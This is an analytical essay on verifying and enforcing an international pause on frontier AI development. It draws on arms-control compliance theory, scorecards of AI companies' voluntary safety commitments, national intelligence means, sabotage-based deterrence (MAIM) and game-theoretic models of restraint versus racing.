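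Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well, because they made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they appear to have. That may be true, but it lets them set aside the best evidence against their theory.

### Shallow and deep promises about AI

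A promise to publish a safety policy is shallow, because writing one takes little effort and some companies had begun publishing theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit asked them to. Full compliance would be useful, but it would be very weak evidence that the same companies would obey a two-year halt.

A halt is a deep commitment for any party that would otherwise have kept building. It may also be harder to enforce than a tariff agreement, because enforcement in the model depends on the injured party being able to punish the cheater later. A country that loses trade one year can raise its tariffs the next. If secret AI development gave the cheater a decisive military advantage, others might never be able to punish it.

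The managerial school answers that a treaty's depth can change. Chayes and Chayes think governments often discover their interests while negotiating, and can start with a modest treaty and tighten it as they learn. Downs and colleagues concede much of this, writing that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But they object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand.

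For AI, whether good faith is enough therefore depends heavily on how much the parties fear the technology. If two governments both expected superintelligence to destroy them, a treaty against it would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and good faith might well be enough. The same treaty would be deep if either government thought that it could build such a system safely and that its rival could not.

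Both sides cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone could check, and compliance was poor. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks in new ships, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Port officials could easily see whether a ship had them, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes present this as parties finding a better rule. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Either way, the rule that worked was one officials could check. Promises about how a company tests its models are more like the old discharge limits, because outsiders can't easily check them.

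### How companies have kept their promises so far

The best evidence comes from eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on what it had published by the end of 2024, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

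The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results table. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks in the table but is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored zero.

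The pattern is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that generate them and passed automatically. The companies that signed first scored better than the second group (69% against 45%), and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely.

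These scores mostly measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. A score can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what any company did.

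The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, while IBM and Samsung had published something else. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but France's Mistral had not published one either.

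The signatories had also made a much deeper promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, but by METR's count only eight include conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the eight, dropped its core commitment to pause.

Even a published framework may commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure only the documents, and a company may behave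 better or worse than its framework. But Stelling and colleagues found much of the language so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes were sensible.

Gallagher thinks the retreats follow from competition rather than negligence, because a company that slows down loses ground to those that do not. If so, help and discussion will not be enough, since the companies understand their promises and could keep them if they accepted losing ground. There is too little evidence to show how common this is. A wider scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Of these, only DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

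## The case for relying on each state's own intelligence and threats

A government that distrusts its rival and cannot inspect the rival's data centres can still watch it with satellites and spies, and threaten to retaliate if it cheats. That may be enough to make an agreement hold. During a two-year pause, the United States and China would each monitor the other by whatever means they had and make clear that they would respond to a violation. Neither would have to open its data centres, share its evidence or reveal how it collected that evidence.

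The main advantage of relying on national intelligence is that states don't have to negotiate access. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. Inspectors thorough enough to tell civilian from military uses would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. A state that watches from outside avoids this problem, and it can start before any agreement exists.

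Only powerful states can rely on their own intelligence and threats. A company cannot lawfully sabotage a competitor's data centre, and most countries have too little leverage to threaten a great power.

### What a state can find out from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five national technical means that could expose forbidden data centres or training runs.

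| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs from the watched state | How that state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment, deliveries, waste heat | Nothing, though a promise not to interfere would help | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy data | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Nothing if spies can get grid data; otherwise permission to install meters | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
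| Customs records | Unusual shipments of chips and parts | Nothing if the exporting countries share their records | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| Financial records | Large or suspicious purchases | Nothing if the payments pass through foreign banks | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Secret sites, and what the chips there are doing | A chance for staff to talk unobserved | Keep the project small and its staff isolated |

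Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, and thermal cameras can pick up the steady temperature of a building whose chips run day and night. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that satellites can tell AI data centres from other data centres, and says they may struggle even to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Larger sites are easier to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite.

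Analysts who have a picture of a building can use energy data to estimate its computing power. An H100, with its share of the surrounding servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a site drawing 14 megawatts could be running about 10,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. However, the estimate doesn't show how much computing the site actually did, and it would be too low if the chips were newer and more efficient than the analyst assumed. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

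Customs and financial records work best when the parts cross borders. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, for example, checks on foreign buyers of American arms before and after shipment. But smugglers can still get many chips past such controls, and the records would reveal even less about a country that made its own chips.

Insiders can reveal what the chips are used for, which pictures and power bills don't show. American law gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch misused its customers' money. An engineer on a secret state project would find it much harder to collect such a reward. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff in case a government stops staff from contacting outsiders, but foreign interviewers would need that government's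 permission.

Together, these methods are better for verifying a limit on the size of data centres than a limit on what runs inside them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that even for finding hidden sites, satellite images and public information will help most when inspectors can also visit suspicious places. A state relying on its own means would have to decide what to do about a suspicious building without going inside.

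### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of how states might use threats to restrain one another's AI projects, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

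The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act first rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The argument starts from the fear that one state alone might have superintelligence. That state might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use such power peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project early. Their threat to do so can work only if four things are true.

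Rivals have to be able to see the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say security at most AI companies is lax enough that a capable foreign government could find out what it wants.

States have to recognise the danger in time. The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, superintelligence arrives months or years after such a process starts.

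States also need a response they would be willing to use. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that begins with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down. They also propose that governments put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

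Finally, the rival has to believe all this. Hendrycks and colleagues write that readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". So even a strategy built on secret intelligence needs common knowledge of the threat, though not of compliance. This requirement is awkward for cyberattacks, because a state that proves it can break into a particular network also shows its rival what to repair.

How likely is this to restrain anyone? Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is trying to stop it. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If it did, the chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage is about 60%. If that happened too, the chance that the United States would back down is also about 60%. Multiplying the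 three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are personal judgments, but they are a useful check on the claim that deterrence will arise by itself. A one-in-four chance of a delay that might last only six months is a weak basis for a two-year pause.

Some critics reject the fear this case starts from. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm or invade a well-prepared nuclear power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If they are right, a rival's AI project is less dangerous, but the threat to attack it is also less credible. Both accept that governments may act on mistaken fears.

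### When the intelligence is wrong

A government acting on its own intelligence can mistake a harmless project for a threat or miss a real advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The United States then sabotages the project and China retaliates. In January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model. DeepSeek had relied partly on better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images.

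The article also suggests that China may have the easier task, since American companies are less secure and Chinese ones work closely with their government. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can study. Spying may also cause problems, because an agent who can check a company's progress can often steal its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistake does more harm when governments have planned to attack based on what they see. They argue more convincingly that MAIM should come with talks and inspections, which would reduce mistakes.

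MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but it is believable only if the threatening state can already tell when the rival has crossed the line. A rival could also approach automated research gradually, with no single step seeming to justify an attack. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can see. This would make deterrence easier to run but would give up some of the benefits of AI.

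Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But taking down a power grid is an obvious act of aggression, while a company that lets AI do slightly more of its research each month may not think it is provoking anyone.

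Even correct intelligence can be hard to use openly. If Washington kept an intercepted message secret to protect its source, allies would have to take its word that a Chinese data centre was breaking the pause. If Washington sabotaged the data centre and turned out to be wrong, Beijing would know it had not broken the pause and would probably conclude that the pause had only been an excuse for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate would confirm its bad intentions, but an innocent government might equally do both after an attack.

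### Projects that are hard to sabotage

Sabotage may also accomplish too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, but this only slowed both sides down.

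Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on despite the threat. They say the threat would still make it spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods. These effects would be useful in a race but less so in a pause, because a secret project that runs a few months late has still broken the agreement.

The threat would weaken further as projects became better protected. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would also need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside projects and interfere with them.

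Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to attack, and Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and fortifying parts of it. These measures would protect the country that took them but make it harder for a rival to see or punish a violation. A government cannot fully follow this advice and also keep its projects exposed enough for MAIM to work.

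### Sabotage and war

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also watch the other obsessively for an ill-defined moment of danger, which he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and he objects that MAIM makes striking first the policy.

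Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of superintelligence would push governments toward such attacks anyway, and that agreed warnings and small first steps would make them less chaotic. But covert attacks are poor warnings, because if a training run fails and the engineers blame a software fault, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. If it discovers who was responsible, it may feel it has to retaliate. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter. He also expects that leaders won't knowingly take large risks, which is some reason to hope that small attacks would not escalate.

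### Confidence that reassures only one side

Good intelligence can reassure the government that has it without reassuring the other, which may not know what its rival has learned. This is dangerous when states threaten each other with sabotage. Even if American spies had established that China was keeping to the pause, Beijing might not know that, and might strike first because it feared an attack. The AI Frontiers article describes how this fear could escalate, with each side tempted to strike because it expects the other to.

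Mazarr would drop the threat of attack. The United States and China would instead publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each learned as much as possible about the other's. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat, but hope that it would lead governments toward shared verification. Delaney also thinks that whether such a balance could last for years would depend largely on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to break out first.

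This brings them close to the people who demand proof, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves regard treaties without verification as toothless. Both positions fail if a violation goes undetected, but they differ over who has to detect it. If the United States found a forbidden training run through a source it could never reveal, and quietly disabled it, deterrence would have worked even if no other government ever learned of the violation.

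## How sure each party must be: the payoffs of restraint and cheating

A government deciding whether to keep to a two-year pause could mistakenly hold back while its rival rushes ahead, or rush when its rival would have held back. How sure it needs to be that the rival will hold back depends on how bad each mistake would be. Game theory offers a way to calculate the required confidence, which varies greatly with how the government thinks advanced AI would affect it.

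### Two games

Suppose each of two governments must either restrain its AI development or rush, without seeing what the other has chosen. Four letters stand for what each outcome is worth to the first government:

| | Its rival restrains | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | R | S |
| It rushes | T | P |

In both games that people usually apply to AI, R is higher than P, so the governments would rather restrain together than rush together. P is also higher than S, so neither wants to restrain alone. The games differ in whether R or T is higher.

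In a prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than R. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Both would get short sentences if they kept quiet, but each does better by informing, whatever the other does. A government in this position rushes whether it expects its rival to rush or is certain that its rival will show restraint.

In a stag hunt, R is higher than T. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to stay if the other stays, and to leave if the other leaves.

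The case for demanding proof assumed that a party gains a great deal by secretly cheating while its rival holds back. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, so no amount of evidence that the rival is holding back will persuade a government to do the same, and monitoring helps only if it lets the government punish cheating. In a stag hunt, a party does not gain much by cheating, so good evidence of the rival's restraint can be enough to make a government hold back too.

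Many people assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy, since a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that the loser of the race could not retaliate, so mutual restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND also use the term in the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

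Others think that fear of the technology changes the game. The dispute is largely about which payoffs to put in the table. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race would make loss of control and war between great powers more likely, and that the game is therefore a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt). *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that the game is a stag hunt, but only after raising its value for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

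The governments might also prefer rushing together to restraining together, in which case neither would want an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs like this in each round, with two unsafe developers earning 2 each and two safe ones earning 1 each. But the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Two developers who always play safe finish with 59 on average, while two who always play unsafe finish with 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by playing safe if the risk of disaster over the whole race is above about 13%.

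### The confidence threshold

Let p be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that its rival will restrain itself. On average, restraint is worth pR + (1 − p)S to the government, and rushing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the confidence threshold:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what the government loses if it holds back and its rival rushes. R − T is what it loses if it rushes and its rival holds back. The threshold is 50% when the two losses are equal and 75% when P − S is three times R − T.

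The formula works only if R is higher than T. Otherwise the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no level of confidence is high enough to justify restraint. If S is also higher than P, the government should restrain itself whatever its rival does, so it needs no evidence.

### A worked example

In a 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines a race between two countries. In his illustrative numbers, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

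A country that is sure its rival will rush has a strong reason to rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and means a better world if humanity survives. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith thinks avoiding those extra 40 percentage points could easily be worth more than leading the world that results.

Turning this into a threshold takes some further assumptions, which are added here and are not Carlsmith's. Extinction is worth 0. A world led by the government's own country is worth 1, and a world led by its rival is worth v, which lies between 0 and 1. If neither rushes, the surviving world is worth the midpoint of the two. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Then

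R = 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45v

T = 0.5

S = 0.4v

P = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4v = 0.25 + 0.2v

and the threshold is

p = (0.25 − 0.2v) / (0.2 + 0.25v).

| Value of a world the rival leads (v) | R | T | S | P | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.27 | No level is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 11% |

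The extinction risks are the same in every row, but the confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint ranges from 11% to a level that is impossible to reach. When v is below about 0.11, the government objects so strongly to its rival leading that it would rather take a 50% chance of extinction than share the future, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government that did not care who led would need 11% confidence, because in Carlsmith's example its own system is slightly safer than its rival's.

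Washington and Beijing may each have a different v, and a pause has to satisfy both. Hostility makes this harder because a government that dreads its rival's leadership needs more confidence that the rival is complying, and is probably also less inclined to believe it.

The threshold also depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. If mutual restraint cut the risk only to 20%, a government with a v of 0.3 would need to be 90% confident. At 25%, complete certainty would not be enough. Even excellent monitoring might therefore fail to sustain an agreement between two governments that stopped training but did little safety research in the meantime.

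On the other hand, Carlsmith points out that two rushing countries might be more dangerous than one, since either could lose control of its system. Suppose the risk when both rush is 80%. When v is 0.3, the threshold drops to about 11%. When v is 0.6, the government should hold back even if it knows its rival is rushing.

The forum post uses a simpler model, in which nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + k). Ash's 50% is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that an agreement is then feasible as far as game theory goes.

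That is a little too optimistic, because a government only just frightened enough to want a deal would need nearly perfect verification. In the post's model, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a government must be 100% confident in its rival at the crossover, where the chance of doom is 10%. The required confidence falls to 63% when the chance of doom is 15%, and to 44% when it is 20%. The post does acknowledge that "the hard part is verification and assurance".

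### Rivals who are behind, or see no danger

A country that is losing the race may see the choice between pausing and racing differently from the leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each face this choice. They assume that a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and they express the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

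Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what superintelligence would require. The formulas in the paper imply that once C reaches about 1.6, each will pause if the other does, and once C reaches about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between those values they are in a stag hunt.

Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both do the same thing. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4. But the rival will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two values of C "Subversion". Better monitoring would show the leader that its rival is racing, which it could already expect, and would not change what either country wants to do.

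This model is limited because the countries choose only once and consider losing control equally bad. In reality they may disagree about the danger, and Carlsmith thinks such disagreement could make matters worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. An actor that doesn't believe in the risk will rush regardless of what others do, and won't want a deal under which everyone slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of two competing firms, includes "crazy" firms that never stop. A firm that knew its rival was crazy would earn more by racing on than by stopping.

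Against such a rival, p is close to zero, and inspectors can only confirm that. The other government would do better to try to persuade the rival that the danger is real, or to work on penalties that would matter to a rival that does not believe in the danger.

Carlsmith also worries that leaders may misjudge the consequences of their choices, have destructive values or act irrationally. Two governments could also be confident about each other's data centres but continue research on better algorithms because each expects the other to do so in secret.

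A government's estimate of how likely its rival is to comply can rise as monitoring finds nothing wrong, though how far depends on what the monitoring would have caught. The estimate also depends on what the rival expects the government to do. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable, so a government that announces its rival is bound to cheat may cause the race it predicts. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to signal credibly that they are willing to do their part.

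### When cheating can be punished later

During a two-year pause, each government decides many times whether to comply, since it can reconsider at any time. As in Downs and colleagues' tariff model, the threat to stop cooperating with a government that cheats can keep both complying, but in a pause, monitoring may miss the cheating or raise a false alarm.

Suppose that in each period cooperation is worth s more to a government than racing, and that cheating brings a one-time gain of g. Monitoring catches a cheat with probability q and raises a false alarm about a compliant party with probability f. After any alarm, true or false, cooperation ends for good. Each period counts for δ (delta) times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1.

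If both governments comply, the agreement is worth V to each. V consists of this period's s plus the value of continuing, if no false alarm intervenes:

V = s + δ(1 − f)V, so V = s / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

A government that cheats once gains g now but lowers the chance that the agreement survives the period from 1 − f to 1 − q. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ δ(q − f)s / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

Suppose cheating gains a party as much as three periods of cooperation, so that g = 3 and s = 1, and there are no false alarms. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9q, and a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If δ is 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5q, and even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the cheater would lose only half of what it gains.

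False alarms make deterrence harder, because a government that may lose the agreement anyway has less reason to protect it. With δ at 0.9 and the same gain from cheating:

| Chance of a false alarm in each period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | Even certain detection fails |

A more sensitive alarm can therefore be a worse deterrent. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, Lippitz and Strait (1989) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory modelled a government that decides once whether to cheat. Suppose it values undetected cheating at 1, accepted compliance at 0.8, being caught at 0.2 and a false accusation at 0. Their condition for compliance is then 0.8x + 0.8y > 1, where x is the chance of catching a cheat and y is the chance of not accusing an honest party. An inspector with an x of 50% and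 a y of 95% deters cheating. Raising x to 90% would not deter it if y fell to 30%, because an honest government would then be falsely accused 70% of the time.

Only a better monitoring system can improve both numbers at once. Governments can also investigate an alarm before they act on it, as the United States did for years over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. This would keep many agreements from ending over a false alarm, but it would also give a real cheater more time.

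### Why a short race is harder to police

In this model, δ reflects both patience and the chance that the two governments will still be able to reward and punish each other in the next period. If there is a 40% chance each year that one country gains a lead so large that the other can no longer punish it, δ cannot be higher than 0.6.

A short, decisive race to superintelligence would look like that, and the gain from cheating would probably also be far larger than three periods of cooperation. Trade agreements, which leave time to retaliate, are closer to the case with a δ of 0.9. More frequent inspections would help with AI because parties could respond earlier in the race, but they cannot help much if the first successful violation decides it.

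If a government feared its own secret project, g could be small or even negative, and the government would hardly need the threat of punishment to deter it. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both the danger and repeated choices. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm advances beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

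Pacing can last only when the risk is intermediate or high. At high risk, a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either pacing or such a race can last. Each firm can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other breaks away, but neither can start it just by slowing down. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately.

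Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their newest models until they deploy them. If the risk is low, firms will not pace even if hidden models become known quickly. If the risk is high enough, they can pace however long the delay before hidden models become known. At intermediate levels of risk, they can pace only if the delay is short enough, and the longest acceptable delay can change sharply with the risk. With profit and discount figures from the same example, but a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formula implies that raising the risk by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8 on their scale, roughly quadruples the longest acceptable delay.

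Monitoring therefore matters most to parties that are worried enough to want restraint but not worried enough to restrain themselves regardless. The model describes profit-seeking firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China. Governments that also cared about their citizens' lives would find pacing easier to sustain.

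### What happens after detection

A party loses very little by cheating if inspectors find the violation but nobody punishes it. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in "After Detection—What?", an article published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that even very good inspections would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

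In the formula for deterrence, q should therefore be the chance that the other side detects a violation and responds to it. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations but their government acts on only a third of those. Then q is 30%, which is slightly too low to deter the cheater in the example where δ is 0.9, even with no false alarms.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divided the possible consequences of a violation into four: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the earlier situation, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, he expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, since the injured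 country might care more about other policies than about a past violation.

Restoring the earlier situation is also a weak deterrent. In an AI pause, the injured government would do this by training large models again. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheater that escaped detection would win and one that was caught would be no worse off than without a treaty. In AI, even a cheater that was caught would often come out ahead, since it would keep whatever it had learned before anyone found out.

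Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to leave the cheater worse off than if there had been no treaty. That requires what he called a "double sacrifice" by the injured country, which must pay for a larger military and accept a more dangerous competition. Roberts describes him as clearly pessimistic about whether governments would do this.

In a stag hunt, the threat to resume the AI race is believable. With Carlsmith's risks and a v of 0.3, a government that finds its rival rushing gets 0.31 from rushing too and only 0.12 from holding back. But the frightened leader in Roussel and colleagues' model would rather keep pausing even while the other country races. That leader's threat to resume would be empty, and the other country would probably know it. Such a leader would need a punishment they were less afraid to use, such as cutting off chip supplies.

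### Changing the payoffs

Parties can also make restraint easier by changing what they stand to gain and lose. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to part of the formula for the confidence threshold, although OpenAI describes them only in words.

| Condition | What changes | OpenAI's example |
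|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud specialists from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | S rises | A manufacturer that gives up lead solder loses little if a competitor keeps using it, because the EU requires lead-free products |
| Low advantage | T falls | A company that makes non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they don't fit most devices |
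| Shared downside | T and P fall | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up and paid for a private regulator |

A modest change in the payoffs can greatly reduce the evidence a party needs. In the worked example with v = 0.3, raising R or S by 0.1, or lowering T by 0.1, reduces the confidence threshold from 69% to about 51%.

Some measures limit the harm from cheating but also make it easier to cheat. If governments kept their chips in working order during a pause, each could catch up sooner after the other cheated, and so would lose less, but each could also start cheating sooner. Closing markets to unapproved models does not have this drawback. A company would earn little from secretly training a model that it could not sell in either the United States or China, though the rule would do much less to discourage a military project, which does not depend on sales.

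## Whether the evidence must be shared and public

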